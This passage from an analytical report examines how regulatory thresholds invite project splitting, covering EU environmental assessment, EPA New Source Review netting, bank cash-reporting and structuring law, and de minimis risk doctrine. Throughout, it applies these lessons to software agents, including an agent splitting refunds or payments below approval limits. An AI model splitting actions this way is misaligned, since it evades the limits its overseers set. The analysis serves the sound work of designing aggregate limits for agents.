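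Bunching shows that a limit changes what developers do, but it doesn't show how much harm escapes review. Some developers did build less. According to Frankham, a developer with permission to feed 75 MW into the grid would often build 50 MW and leave the rest of the connection unused. The smaller project affects the landscape less but also produces less clean electricity.

Others may have split a larger scheme. In 2022 a council received applications for two 49.9 MW solar farms on adjacent sites with the same landowner. One agent submitted both on behalf of two companies with the same address. The council asked the Planning Inspectorate, the government's planning agency, for advice. *Advice to Newark and Sherwood District Council* (2022) mentions relevant facts, such as whether the farms would share a grid connection, a builder or an operator, and says that they would probably look like a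 single solar park. But the Inspectorate knew of no court ruling on the point and gave no view on which procedure applied. The trade publication PV Tech, in *UK large-scale post-subsidy pipeline soars 67% in just six months, topping 4.2GW*, suggested that six separate 50 MW sites would probably be far less risky for a developer than one 300 MW project.

A developer can also stay below a limit by choosing how to measure. The Planning Inspectorate's *General Advice 00312* records a query about a solar farm with 205,656 panels and a claimed capacity of 49 MW. If each panel could produce more than about 243 watts, the panels together would exceed 50 MW. The Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Mr Grubb* shows that government policy has since settled on counting the capacity of the inverters, which convert the panels' current into the kind the grid uses. A developer can therefore install more panels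 than the inverters can fully use, a practice called overplanting. Evans reports in *Clarity on solar ‘overplanting’* that the High Court has accepted this where the developer has a proper justification.

Counting inverters gives a clear answer, but it moves the measure further from the effects that neighbours care about, because extra panels cover more land without adding to the official capacity. Even without extra panels, a 49.9 MW solar farm could cover from 80 to 112 hectares, based on the 1.6 to 2.25 hectares per megawatt in government guidance.

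There is less numerical evidence on splitting to avoid environmental assessment itself. *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment* (Enríquez de Salamanca, 2016) examined Spanish law, court cases and practice and concluded that splitting is much more common than generally accepted. Most efforts to prevent it have focused on developers who want to avoid an assessment, but the paper found several ways of splitting and several reasons for it. *Examining 'Salami-Slicing' in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ghirxi, 2023) distinguishes division into phases from division by territory. For example, a road builder could apply for one stretch this year and the next stretch later, or seek separate approval from each district along the route.

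A developer can also accept an assessment but leave part of the project out of it, such as the line that connects a power plant to the grid. Enríquez de Salamanca recommends preventing such exclusions and requiring officials to settle the scope of every assessment in advance. Other recommendations include explicit bans on splitting, a larger role for the authority that approves the project, and stronger assessment of whole plans and programmes before developers propose individual projects.

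Ghirxi interviewed ten officials, consultants, developers and campaigners in Malta, whose explanations for project splitting included developers' resistance to assessment, political influence and weak public participation. Ten interviews can suggest why developers split projects, but they can't show how often it happens. Researchers will struggle to measure the rate reliably because a successful split looks like several ordinary small projects.

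### Lower limits and checks below them

One fix is to lower the threshold where damage would matter more. England, Germany and Austria have lower thresholds near sensitive places. According to ARROWS's *When Smaller Czech Construction Projects Trigger Mandatory EIA*, Czech law requires screening for a project below the normal threshold if it reaches 25% of that threshold and lies in a national park, a protected landscape area or the buffer zone around one. The normal threshold for a warehouse complex is 6,000 m², so in these areas it falls to 1,500 m².

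ARROWS, a law firm, gives the example of a developer who divides a 15,000 m² logistics park into three halls of 5,000 m² and applies for each at a different time. Outside a protected area, each hall is below the 6,000 m² threshold, so the authority has to prove that they belong together. In a protected area, each hall triggers screening by itself, and the developer would need eleven halls to stay below the limit. The 25% rule therefore makes splitting harder, but it doesn't require the halls' areas to be added together.

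Under Annex I, an extension to a project automatically needs an assessment only if it meets the threshold "in itself". Read literally, this would let the owner of a 24-hectare quarry add another 24 hectares without triggering the automatic assessment required above 25 hectares. Annex II partly closes the gap by requiring states to screen extensions that may have significant adverse effects. Czech authorities may also require screening for an extension of at least 25% of the original capacity. Unless the authority counted extensions together, an owner could add 72% in three extensions of 24% each without reaching that threshold.

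Ireland lowered its thresholds for peat extraction and new forests in 2001 to comply with the Court's ruling, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Irish planning authorities now also check listed projects that fall below the thresholds. The authority first examines at least the project's nature, size or location. If it sees no real likelihood of significant effects, the check ends. If it has serious doubts, the developer must supply more information for a full screening. If significant effects look likely, the developer must prepare an assessment report.

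An Irish threshold therefore guarantees an assessment for large projects without exempting small ones. A project of more than 500 homes automatically needs an assessment, but an official still looks at one with 499. The drawback is that officials must spend some time on every small project on the list. The changes also did not end the dispute over peat extraction, and the European Commission referred Ireland to the Court over it again at least fifteen years after the original ruling.

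England and France have a less demanding version, which Fieldfisher Ireland calls a safety net. They exempt projects below a threshold but can still pick out an individual project that might cause serious damage. This takes less work than checking every project below the threshold, but it relies on someone noticing such a project. Germany has no such provision.

### Whether screening could replace thresholds

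Enríquez de Salamanca would go further and replace thresholds with case-by-case examination, which the Netherlands already mainly relies on. With no number to stay below, a developer has no reason to build at 49.9 MW, and an official can treat a small quarry in a nature reserve differently from the same quarry elsewhere. But officials would have to make many decisions, and the directive normally allows up to 90 days for each. Fieldfisher Ireland expects many of these examinations would be unnecessary.

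*The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (2018) raises a more serious doubt. It reviewed ten environmental assessments from British Columbia and scored how the assessors had decided whether effects were significant. The assessors mostly relied on reasoned argument and used numerical thresholds for less than 10% of the things they evaluated. Whenever an impact exceeded a threshold, they called it insignificant, for reasons such as its limited area or duration, uncertainty in the model, or conditions that had already passed the threshold before the project. Sometimes they substituted a more lenient threshold.

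The argument from existing conditions is particularly bad when harm is cumulative. If a river is already over its pollution limit, the developer of each new factory can claim that it will add only a little, and the claim becomes easier to make as the river gets more polluted. Annex III instead treats places that already fail environmental standards as sensitive.

The study shows that judgment can fail in a consistent direction. But it covers ten assessments from one province, so it can't show how officials behave in Europe, and its thresholds applied within full assessments rather than deciding which projects received one. It recommends making government thresholds legally enforceable. This is aimed at assessors, who can explain away a number that doesn't bind them, while Enríquez de Salamanca's apparently opposite advice is aimed at developers, who can design around a fixed number before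 review begins.

Screening can also miss splitting. Like the American rule on pending proposals, the directive does not cover an application that the same developer plans to submit later. If a developer builds a housing estate in three equal phases, the official who screens the first may see only a third of the estate. Officials see the whole estate only when they screen the final phase, after the council has already approved the other two thirds.

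For these reasons, screening works better as an addition to thresholds than as a replacement. Fixed thresholds suit the largest projects, while lower thresholds with a brief check can catch many small projects whose location makes them significant. Most of the countries in Fieldfisher Ireland's comparison combine the two in some form. A proposed EU regulation to speed up assessments would create a common procedure without directly amending the directive, according to the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026).

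None of this makes anyone responsible for keeping a total between applications. Rebecca Nelson, a legal scholar, addresses that problem in *Regulating a Thousand Cuts* (2025). Hamman (2025), in *What can law offer the challenge of cumulative effects?*, calls it the most comprehensive work on what law can do about cumulative harm. Nelson argues that the rules must do four connected things: define what to protect and what counts as protecting it, produce and combine information about the harm, keep the total within acceptable limits, and coordinate the agencies involved. Screening a project does some of this, but only when a developer applies. Nelson wants laws that generate information about cumulative harm as well as laws that use existing information.

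Nelson's case studies are groundwater in California, the Great Barrier Reef and alpine grasslands in Italy. A running total would suit the groundwater best, because all the wells in a basin deplete the same stock, and officials can add up the cubic metres pumped by different users. It would suit the reef and the grasslands less well. Several different pressures damage a reef, and there is no obvious common unit for adding a tonne of polluted run-off to a degree of warming.

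## Emission and cash-reporting limits that add up related actions

Two American rules come closer to an impact budget than environmental review does, because both add up separate actions. Under the Clean Air Act, a large factory or power plant needs a permit before making a change that would raise its emissions by a set number of tons a year. Part of the calculation covers about five years of changes at the plant. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and it must combine the transactions it knows one customer made in a day.

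### The limits for industrial plants

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states run the permit program, New Source Review. It is strictest for "major" sources, which are generally plants that could emit at least 100 tons a year of a pollutant if they belong to one of 28 listed categories, such as oil refineries, or 250 tons if they don't. Before making a significant change to such a plant, the owner must show that it will use the best available pollution controls and won't cause the air to violate national standards, and the public must have a hearing. The requirements are tougher where the air already fails those standards. Complying can be expensive, and so can being caught without a permit. *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects*, by the law firm Sidley, describes a case in which a court imposed a $100 million penalty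 over a coke plant and ordered the operator to obtain a permit.

*Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), covers areas that meet air quality standards and defines a "significant" increase numerically.

| Pollutant | Significant increase (tons a year) |
|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 100 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 40 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 40 |
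| Volatile organic compounds, which help form ozone | 40 |
| Coarser particles (PM10) | 15 |
| Fine particles (PM2.5), emitted directly | 10 |
| Lead | 0.6 |

Smaller increases are exempt as trivial, an approach that a federal appeals court allowed in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979). But within 10 km of certain national parks and wilderness areas, any increase is significant if it would noticeably raise the pollutant's concentration there. The rule also exempts routine maintenance and, usually, longer operating hours, so a plant can often emit more by running for longer.

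### How the calculation works

The owner calculates the increase before construction starts, using two tests. The project test covers only the equipment the project affects. For existing equipment, the owner takes the highest annual emissions it expects in the five years after the project (ten for some expansions) and subtracts a baseline. The baseline is the average over any 24 consecutive months the owner picks from the previous ten years, or five for power plants. The owner leaves out emissions the old equipment could have produced anyway for unrelated reasons, such as growing demand. For new equipment, the owner counts the full potential to emit.

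The result can depend on which past months are used for comparison. Suppose a factory's boiler emitted 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year during a busy period eight years ago and 70 tons a year recently. After the project, it will emit 130 tons a year. The increase is 60 tons compared with recent years but 30 compared with the busy period. The owner may use the busy period if those emissions would comply with today's limits.

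If the project's increase reaches the limit, the owner applies the netting test to the whole plant. The owner adds that increase to the plant's other increases and decreases from five years before construction until the new emissions begin. A decrease counts only if regulators can enforce it, they have not relied on it to issue a current permit, and it matters about as much for public health as the increase it offsets. The plant needs the permit if the net increase also reaches the limit.

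Suppose a factory installs two ovens, each adding 30 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If the ovens count as separate projects, each passes the project test because it adds less than 40 tons, and the factory emits 60 tons more a year without a major permit. If they count as one project, the 60 tons exceed the limit and the owner must apply the netting test. With no other recent changes, the factory needs the permit. If it closed a furnace three years ago and cut 25 tons a year, the net increase is 35 tons, so it doesn't need the permit.

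The owner has to check the five-year total only after a single project reaches the limit, whereas a real budget would require a check at every change. If the factory later installed a third oven that added 45 tons, the netting test would count all three ovens, for a total of 105 tons. A company that kept every project below 40 tons would never have to apply the netting test.

The EPA also requires detailed records of any project expected to reach half the limit, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Each 30-ton oven would therefore require detailed records. Three 19-ton ovens would add 57 tons without requiring them, although the program for smaller sources requires less detailed records for many such projects.

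### When two projects count as one

In 2006 the EPA proposed combining plant changes that depended on one another technically or economically, and it tried to define both kinds of dependence. Commenters objected that the definitions were too rigid, and one said an easy test of economic dependence was "virtually impossible" to write. The agency largely agreed. In *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2009), it stopped trying to write a bright-line test and told plants to combine changes that are "substantially related".

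Changes are substantially related if they have an apparent technical or economic connection, or if one could operate alone but would lose much of its benefit without the other. The EPA gives the example of a car factory that expands its coating line and installs a larger oven to cure the extra coating, which are substantially related changes. A boiler upgrade that provides higher-pressure steam for a pump elsewhere in the factory probably isn't substantially related to them, even if the boiler also heats air for the coating line. Changes aren't substantially related just because they all help the company make cars.

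The two 30-ton ovens would therefore count as one project if they served the same new production line, and probably as two if they made unrelated products on separate lines. The ovens emit 60 extra tons either way, but the combined effect of unrelated projects can go uncounted, as it can under the independent utility test.

The EPA presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate projects. It reasons that the longer the gap, the less likely it is that the company deliberately split a larger project. Evidence that the company planned to build in phases can overcome the presumption. The EPA also does not combine projects merely because they happen at the same time. The agency suspended this policy before it took effect and proposed revoking it in 2010, then confirmed it in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018).

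Under the three-year presumption, unlike under the American pipeline rulings, owners know how long to wait before a later project normally counts as separate. This also helps anyone who wants to split a project. A company that writes down its plans for later phases is also easier to challenge than one that keeps them vague. State and local agencies issue the vast majority of major permits, and the test does not bind those with their own approved programs.

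### Accepting a cap

A plant can also stay below a limit by accepting a legal restriction on how it operates. The rule counts new equipment as if it ran at full capacity all year, but it treats an enforceable limit on hours, fuel or materials as part of the design. For example, a generator that emits 60 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour could emit about 263 tons if it ran all year. If its permit allows only 1,000 hours a year, it counts as 30 tons. The restriction works as long as someone checks the hours. A shop could limit its agent in a similar way by giving it a payment account that holds only $5,000.

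Some plants accept a plantwide limit, which caps their total emissions of one pollutant. While a plant complies, its individual projects are not subject to the usual tests for that pollutant. This limit is the program's closest equivalent to an impact budget. Splitting a project into smaller ones does not avoid the cap, because it applies to the plant's total emissions.

Projects below the major limits may soon get less public scrutiny. Many still need a state permit, and in July 2026 the EPA proposed letting states decide whether to require public notice and a 30-day comment period for some of these permits. *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 4,200 comments and was not yet final in early October. The dispute has centred on data centres, whose backup generators and gas-powered equipment can pollute the air nearby. Without public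 notice, outsiders would find it harder to spot a project that had been split to stay below the limits.

### Decreases inside a project

Since 2020 the EPA's rules have let owners count decreases as well as increases in the project test. *Good News on New Source Review*, a note by the environmental consultancy ALL4, gives the example of a plant that replaces coal-fired equipment with gas-fired equipment. The owner can subtract the coal emissions without going through the netting test. This is reasonable when the replacement is one project, but it means that owners can now benefit from bundling changes as well as from splitting them.

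The D.C. Circuit illustrated this with a plant that makes three changes under a 40-ton limit. Two increase emissions by 30 and 60 tons, and one decreases them by 25 tons. The 60-ton increase would once have failed the project test. Now the owner can combine it with the decrease, if they belong to the same project, for a net increase of 35 tons. If the 30-ton increase is a separate project, both projects pass, although the plant's emissions rise by 65 tons.

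The project test also has no five-year window, so an owner can count a decrease in emissions that has not happened yet. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, has been building two gas turbines at its Cumberland coal plant without a major permit by relying on future decreases. The plant can run the new turbines alongside the old units until the old units retire.

According to *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy* (Guillén, 2026), industry had long argued that the cost of the old method discouraged upgrades, while environmental groups called the new method a loophole. In July 2025 the EPA withdrew a proposal that would have clarified what counts as a project and required more records. On 28 July 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the 2020 rule but left room for challenges to particular projects whose emission decreases come too late.

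The court accepted the EPA's decision not to make the "substantially related" test binding. One of the agency's reasons was that it had not seen improper bundling or splitting in earlier permit decisions. This is weak evidence, because successful splits are hard to detect. A shop that let an agent's savings offset the agent's losses would have a similar problem. It would need to wait for the savings to arrive and check that the agent had not chosen a convenient set of transactions to group.

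### The $10,000 cash rule

A bank must report to the Treasury when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day. The current section on *Aggregation* treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. If a bank knows that a customer deposited $6,000 in cash at each of two branches on a Tuesday, it must therefore file a report, whatever the customer's reason for making two deposits.

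The Treasury totals cash in and cash out separately and, unlike the EPA, does not allow netting. A customer who deposits $11,000 and withdraws it the same afternoon therefore still triggers reporting.

| Question | Permit for a modified plant | Cash report |
|---|---|---|
| Which effects count? | Emissions of each regulated pollutant | Cash paid in or taken out |
| Against what baseline? | Average emissions over 24 months that the owner picks | No cash transaction |
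| In what unit? | Tons a year, separately for each pollutant | US dollars |
| Added up across which actors? | Units in one industry, on adjoining land and under common control | Anyone the bank knows is acting for the same person |
| Over what period? | One project, then about five years if the project reaches the limit | One business day |
| Measured by whom? | The plant's owner | The bank |
| With what consequence? | A permit before construction | A report, while the transaction goes ahead |

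The addition is automatic only when the bank knows who is behind each transaction. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, had to issue guidance on businesses with the same owner after a ruling about someone who owned three companies and used money from one company's account to pay the others' expenses. CustomsMobile's *Aggregation* sets out the casino rule, which defines knowledge more fully. A casino counts as knowing about linked transactions if any employee learns of them at work, including by examining the casino's records.

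The rule does not add up cash transactions across days or banks, so a customer could deposit $9,000 on each of five days, or at each of five banks on one day, and move $45,000 without triggering a report.

### Ratzlaf and the proof of intent

Congress deals with those gaps by making it a separate crime, called structuring, to break up a transaction to evade the report. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino and the banks would have to report a payment that large, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each, so no bank had a total it needed to report.

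The Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four, despite strong evidence of deliberate splitting. The law punished only someone who "willfully" broke the rule, and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports and set out to avoid them. Until 1993 the federal appeals courts had uniformly taken the opposite view, according to the Justice Department's *Structuring*.

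Congress responded by deleting the word "willful" from the structuring law, as Williams explains in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the defendant knew splitting transactions was a crime. But the ban covers only people who act "for the purpose of evading" the report, so prosecutors must still prove why someone chose those amounts. A shopkeeper who banks $9,000 every evening because that is what the shop earns leaves the same deposit records as one who holds back cash to stay below $10,000.

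### Adding up or proving intent

To add up transactions automatically, a bank needs to know their amounts, their dates and who is behind them, but not anyone's motive. The rule therefore catches both accidental and deliberate splitting, and it produces many reports about people who have done nothing wrong. These reports are tolerable partly because they don't delay the customer. If every total above $10,000 froze the account until an official had reviewed it, there would be much more pressure to raise the limit.

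A ban on intentional splitting can cover any number of banks, days or accomplices. But investigators have to notice the pattern and then find evidence of its purpose, usually after the money has moved. They will miss people who hide their purpose well, and the ban doesn't apply to people who split payments for some other reason, even if the combined effect is just as large. The ban works mainly by deterring people who understand the risk of prosecution.

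Automatic addition would work almost unchanged for software agents, since the shop's payment system can total refunds across every copy of the agent, as a bank totals cash transactions across branches. The shop could also adopt a stricter version of the casino rule and treat itself as knowing whatever its logs contain. Nobody could then excuse a missed total by saying that no one had put two records together. The same gaps would remain, because an agent that can pay through two providers, like a customer with two banks, could exceed a limit without either one detecting it unless someone combines the accounts.

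Intent is a much worse test for the agent itself, which may split payments without any plan that anyone could discover. Its written reasoning might mention a limit and a way around it, but the absence of such a passage would prove little. The threat of prosecution also has no obvious effect on software. A ban on structuring makes more sense for the people involved, such as a customer who submits forty claims of $499 each, or a manager who sets up an agent to pay a large bill in instalments too small to need approval.

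The EPA's test for related changes is a compromise, since it depends on how actions fit together and does not require proof of motive. Software could apply a simple version by treating all refunds on one order, or all file deletions in one task, as a single action. A subtler version would be difficult to automate. The EPA could not write a general definition even for factories, where projects take months and come with engineering plans. Its officials decide case by case, which would be far too slow for a busy agent.

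Both American rules can add up separate actions because dollars and tons can be counted. The EPA has trouble deciding what counts as one project, but it can easily add 30 tons of nitrogen oxides to another 30. It doesn't assume that reaching the limit for one pollutant does as much harm as reaching the limit for another, so each pollutant has its own limit and there is no limit on the combination. A project could therefore add 39 tons of nitrogen oxides, 39 tons of sulphur dioxide and 99 tons of carbon monoxide and stay below all three limits. If reaching each limit did mean the same amount of harm, that project would do almost three times the harm that triggers review.

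A shop could likewise set one limit for dollars refunded and another for emails sent, but it would have to decide for itself how many emails are as serious as a $500 refund. Even a count of addresses disclosed to the wrong person would be a poor measure of harm, because the harm depends on whose address it is and who receives it.

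## De minimis risk: when a danger is too small to count

Every threshold exempts small actions on the assumption that they matter little. The legal term *de minimis*, for something too small to count, comes from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Regulators of chemicals and radiation apply the idea to probabilities as well as quantities, asking how unlikely a death must be before an agency may ignore it. The answer matters for an impact budget because an agent that takes millions of actions could impose millions of tiny risks.

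### What courts let agencies ignore

*Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979) let the EPA exempt trivial increases in air pollution, but it also limited such exemptions. The D.C. Circuit said that most statutes let an agency exempt cases where regulation would bring "a gain of trivial or no value". The agency has to prove that the gain is trivial. It can't use the doctrine when regulation would do some good but the agency thinks the cost is too high. For that, it needs a statute that lets it weigh costs against benefits.

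The same distinction applies to the shop's refunds. Nobody gains anything from reviewing a two-cent refund. Approving $200 refunds without review because reviewers are expensive may also be sensible, but the shop is then accepting a real loss to save money, and it should know roughly how large the loss is.

A year later the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It argued that no level was known to be safe, so it should set the lowest feasible one. The Court rejected the new limit. Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit probably posed a "significant" risk.

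Stevens said this requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and gave two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly wouldn't be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

One illustration gives the risk of a single drink, while the other gives the risk of a habit. Someone who drinks five glasses of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks. If each drink carries a one-in-a-billion risk of death, the total risk is about 1 in 8,000. If 340 million people did the same, about 43,000 of them would die.

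The industry's own estimate in the case shows a similar effect. The industry's witness calculated that the old benzene level would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that seemingly small number comes to a 1 in 2,000 risk of death for each worker, half the risk in Stevens's second illustration.

Chief Justice Burger, who agreed with the result, cited *Alabama Power* and wrote that OSHA could choose not to regulate de minimis risks. But Congress can forbid this. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned food additives that cause cancer, with no exception for small risks. In 1988 the EPA found that four pesticides it had approved as food additives could cause cancer. According to ELR's *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the agency kept the approvals because it considered the risk negligible, and a federal appeals court ruled that this broke the law. Four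 years later, Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause, which suggests that a rule with no exception for small risks is hard to maintain.

### One in a million

The best-known de minimis level is a one-in-a-million chance of cancer over a lifetime. To apply it, an agency estimates a person's chance of cancer with and without exposure to a particular source, and compares the difference with that level. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes several versions in American regulation. The EPA does not require the clean-up of an abandoned waste site if a heavily exposed person's extra risk is below one in a million. The Food and Drug Administration has used the same figure for some food additives, calculating the risk for a person who eats more of the additive than 90% of consumers. OSHA uses about one in a thousand over a working life, the figure in Stevens's illustration.

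Other regulators set different thresholds. The benzene guideline in Health Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* defines an "essentially negligible" lifetime risk as between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The lifetime risk from benzene at the permitted level is partly above that range.

A one-in-a-million limit restricts the risk to one person from one source, but not the number of people or sources. If something imposes that risk on each of 340 million people, about 340 of them will die of it, or roughly five a year over 70 years. Each person can reasonably regard the danger as tiny, but some of them will almost certainly die.

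The risks to one person also add up. If someone faces a thousand independent risks of one in a million, the chance that at least one of them is fatal is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. A regulator who checked each source separately could approve all thousand, although OSHA would treat a single workplace risk of the same size as significant.

In *Against 'Individual Risk'*, Adler argues that regulators should use a measure that grows with the number of people exposed. This would address the 340 deaths, but it would address the thousand sources only if someone also added their risks together.

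### Below regulatory concern

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian uses of radioactive material in the United States, once tried to limit both individual and total risk. In 1985, Congress told it to create a procedure for exempting waste with very little radioactivity. The NRC issued criteria for waste in 1986 and published a much broader policy, called "below regulatory concern", in the Federal Register (1990). The policy covered cleaned-up land and buildings, consumer products containing a little radioactive material, very weakly radioactive waste and the recycling of slightly contaminated equipment.

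The NRC did not claim that small doses were harmless. It assumed that risk is proportional to dose and that no dose is completely safe. It measured dose in rem and estimated that if 10,000 people each received one rem, five would die of cancer. A millirem is a thousandth of a rem. The policy set three limits for each exempt activity, or "practice":

- an average of 10 millirem a year for the most exposed group of people
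- an average of 1 millirem a year for that group if the practice was widespread, as with consumer products (a provisional limit)
- a collective dose of 1,000 person-rem a year, the sum of the doses to everyone exposed

The individual limits allowed a risk far higher than one in a million. By the NRC's estimates, someone who received 10 millirem every year for 70 years would have about a 1 in 2,900 chance of dying of cancer as a result. At 1 millirem a year, the chance would be about 1 in 29,000. The NRC defended the limits by comparing them with natural radiation. People in Denver receive 60 to 70 millirem a year more than people in Washington, and few seem to consider this when they decide where to live.

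The collective limit of 1,000 person-rem a year worked like a budget for each practice. By the NRC's estimate, that dose implies half a death a year, however it is divided among people. But the NRC allowed applicants to leave out anyone who received less than 0.1 millirem a year, because it thought including such tiny doses complicated the calculation and implied more certainty than the science supported. Suppose a product gave 0.09 millirem a year to each of 340 million people. The total under the policy would be zero, although the true total would be 30,600 person-rem a year, which implies about 15 deaths a year.

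The NRC also knew that applicants might split their activities. It promised to define each practice broadly, so that it could judge an exemption "in its entirety and not in a piecemeal fashion". It would not let anyone dilute or divide radioactive material to avoid controls. But each practice had its own collective limit. Commissioner James Curtiss pointed out that fifteen exempt practices close to the limit would cause between five and ten deaths or other health effects a year. He wanted a limit of 100 person-rem instead.

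Chairman Kenneth Carr replied that the NRC had already exempted products with doses of this size. Smoke detectors accounted for 800 person-rem a year, watches with luminous dials for 1,200 and gas lantern mantles for 8,600. He also cited a United Nations committee's view that the most likely result of a few hundred person-rem is no deaths. That is true of a single practice, where the chance of no deaths in a year is about 61% even at the full 1,000 person-rem, but for fifteen such practices together the chance is about 1 in 1,800.

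The comparison with smoke detectors has another weakness. People accept them partly because they save lives, but the NRC had decided not to consider whether a practice was worth having. Curtiss also objected to that decision.

| Question | One-in-a-million benchmark | Below regulatory concern |
|---|---|---|
| Which effects count? | Cancer | Fatal cancer, estimated from radiation dose |
| Against what baseline? | No exposure to the source | No dose from the practice |
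| In what unit? | Probability for one person | Millirem for individuals, person-rem for the population |
| Added up across which actors? | None; each source stands alone | Everyone engaged in the same practice |
| Over what period? | A lifetime | One year |
| Measured by whom? | Usually the agency | The applicant, with the NRC checking |
| With what consequence? | Below it, the agency usually takes no action | Below the limits, exemption from some or all controls |

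The policy met strong opposition. Greenpeace Action (1990) complained that security staff had behaved threateningly at a public meeting in Atlanta about the policy. Some states wanted to set their own rules for waste, but the NRC insisted on a national standard. Curtiss found it odd that the NRC would call a risk too small for it to worry about and still forbid states to worry about it.

The NRC (1993) reports that it suspended the policy in July 1991 and tried to negotiate a consensus, but gave up in December because it could not get all the affected groups to take part. Congress revoked both the 1986 and 1990 policies in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. The NRC kept its power to grant exemptions case by case, so the revocation did not require it to regulate every trace of radioactivity.

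The argument returned in July 2026, when the NRC proposed dropping its rule that doses must be "as low as is reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quotes the proposed replacement, under which protective measures increase as doses pass set thresholds. The NRC expects this and related changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* reports that some experts had wanted a new "below regulatory concern" threshold, while others warned against weaker protection.

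The proposal still assumes that no dose is free of risk, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and it would leave the basic public limit at 100 millirem a year. The campaign group Committee to Bridge the Gap estimates in *FINAL CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026) that this dose would give cancer to one in 100 people exposed to it. Few people receive close to that much, but the limit allows about ten thousand times the risk that other agencies treat as negligible.

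### Low probability and low expected harm

Two different rules are called de minimis. One excludes an outcome if its probability is low enough. The other excludes it if its expected harm (its probability multiplied by the size of the loss) is low enough. A certain loss of $50 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million have the same expected harm, so the second rule treats them alike. The first rule can exclude the possible $50 million loss while still counting the $50 loss.

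Adler's main argument is against the first rule. Let *p* be the probability of some outcome, *V₁* the expected value of an action if the outcome occurs, and *V₀* its expected value if it doesn't. Standard decision theory values the action at

pV₁ + (1 − p)V₀

As *p* falls, the outcome gradually counts for less. A de minimis rule instead replaces the whole formula with *V₀* once *p* drops below a limit. Adler argues that a perfectly rational decision-maker with unlimited time would have no reason to use such a rule, even if it usually gave nearly the right answer.

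Supporters of a limit also have to explain where it comes from. Peterson (2002), in *What Is a De Minimis Risk?*, distinguishes three approaches: choosing a specific number, ignoring risks that nobody can detect, and ignoring risks below those that occur naturally. One in a million is an example of the first, and the NRC's comparison with Denver resembles the third.

None of the three is very convincing as a general principle. Any specific number is somewhat arbitrary. Detection depends on how good the statistics are, and five extra deaths a year would be undetectable among the hundreds of thousands of Americans who die of cancer. Natural risks aren't acceptable just because they are natural. People build levees against floods, for example. *Naturalness and De Minimis Risk* (Sandin 2005) rejects the natural benchmark.

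Derek Parfit made a more basic objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he listed ignoring small chances as one of several common mistakes in moral arithmetic. He imagined nuclear engineers who ignored any chance of one in a million or less. Each reactor component might then have a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing and causing a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, people would run that risk a million times in ten days.

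Parfit made a similar argument about harms too small to notice. In his example, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The harm in this example is certain, so a limit on probability would not prevent it. A running total would work only if it recorded increases too small for a victim to feel. If each increase were rounded down to zero, as the NRC did with doses below 0.1 millirem, the total would stay at zero.

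### The individuation problem

Any rule that ignores improbable outcomes must specify what counts as one outcome. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of deleting a shop's customer database during the next year, which is far above a limit of one in a million. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the chance of a deletion in any particular second is only about one in three billion. Someone who applied the limit to each second separately would ignore the entire 1% risk.

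The individuation problem is that anyone can describe a risk as many smaller risks, each below the limit. This resembles splitting, in which an agent sends forty claims instead of one, except that only the description changes and the agent's behaviour stays the same.

Very broad descriptions cause the opposite problem. The chance that some agent somewhere will cause some harm this year is close to 100%, so no danger would count as too small under a rule that used this description. Official limits also depend on how a risk is described, including the period it covers. Adler notes that engineers often design levees for the "100-year flood", which a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any given year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one larger flood is 26%.

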